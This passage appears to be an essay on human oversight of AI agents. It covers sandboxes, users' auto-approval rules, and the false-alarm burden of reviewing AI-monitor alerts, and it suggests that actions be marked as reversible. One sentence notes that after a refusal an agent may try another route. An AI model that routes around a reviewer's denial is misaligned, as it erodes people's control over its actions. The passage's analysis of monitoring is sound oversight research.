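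People can also set limits before the agent starts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* suggests that this may still work when agents act too fast, or too often, for anyone to review each step. For example, people can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. Users who are tired of approval requests may also set poor limits. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

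Other people review alerts from software that monitors AI systems. Like security analysts, they see mostly false alarms because the events they are looking for are rare. Suppose the software is as accurate as the very good alarm system described earlier and watches 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. It would produce about 1,010 alerts, ten of them true. Checking them at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. One reviewer could check only about a tenth of the alerts, so whoever writes the job description would have to specify which ones to skip.

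This arithmetic applies to any kind of alert, but the findings about behaviour may not. Students in the simulated chemical plant checked nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.1, while Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands. The testers faced one danger in a session and had no reason to expect it, so hospital wards where one alarm in 100 needs action may be a closer comparison. The students could also check an alarm quickly and always get the right answer, whereas judging an agent's code takes skill and may leave the reviewer unsure.

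Agents differ from alarm systems in other ways too. A new version may make fewer mistakes or different ones, so a reviewer's experience of the old one soon goes out of date. After a refusal, an agent may try another route and make another request, so careful reviewers may create more work for themselves. But people can undo many software actions, while they can seldom undo the accidents that alarms warn about, such as explosions or deaths. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action is recoverable. Users could then let the agent carry out reversible actions, review them together later, and give immediate attention only to those they can't undo.
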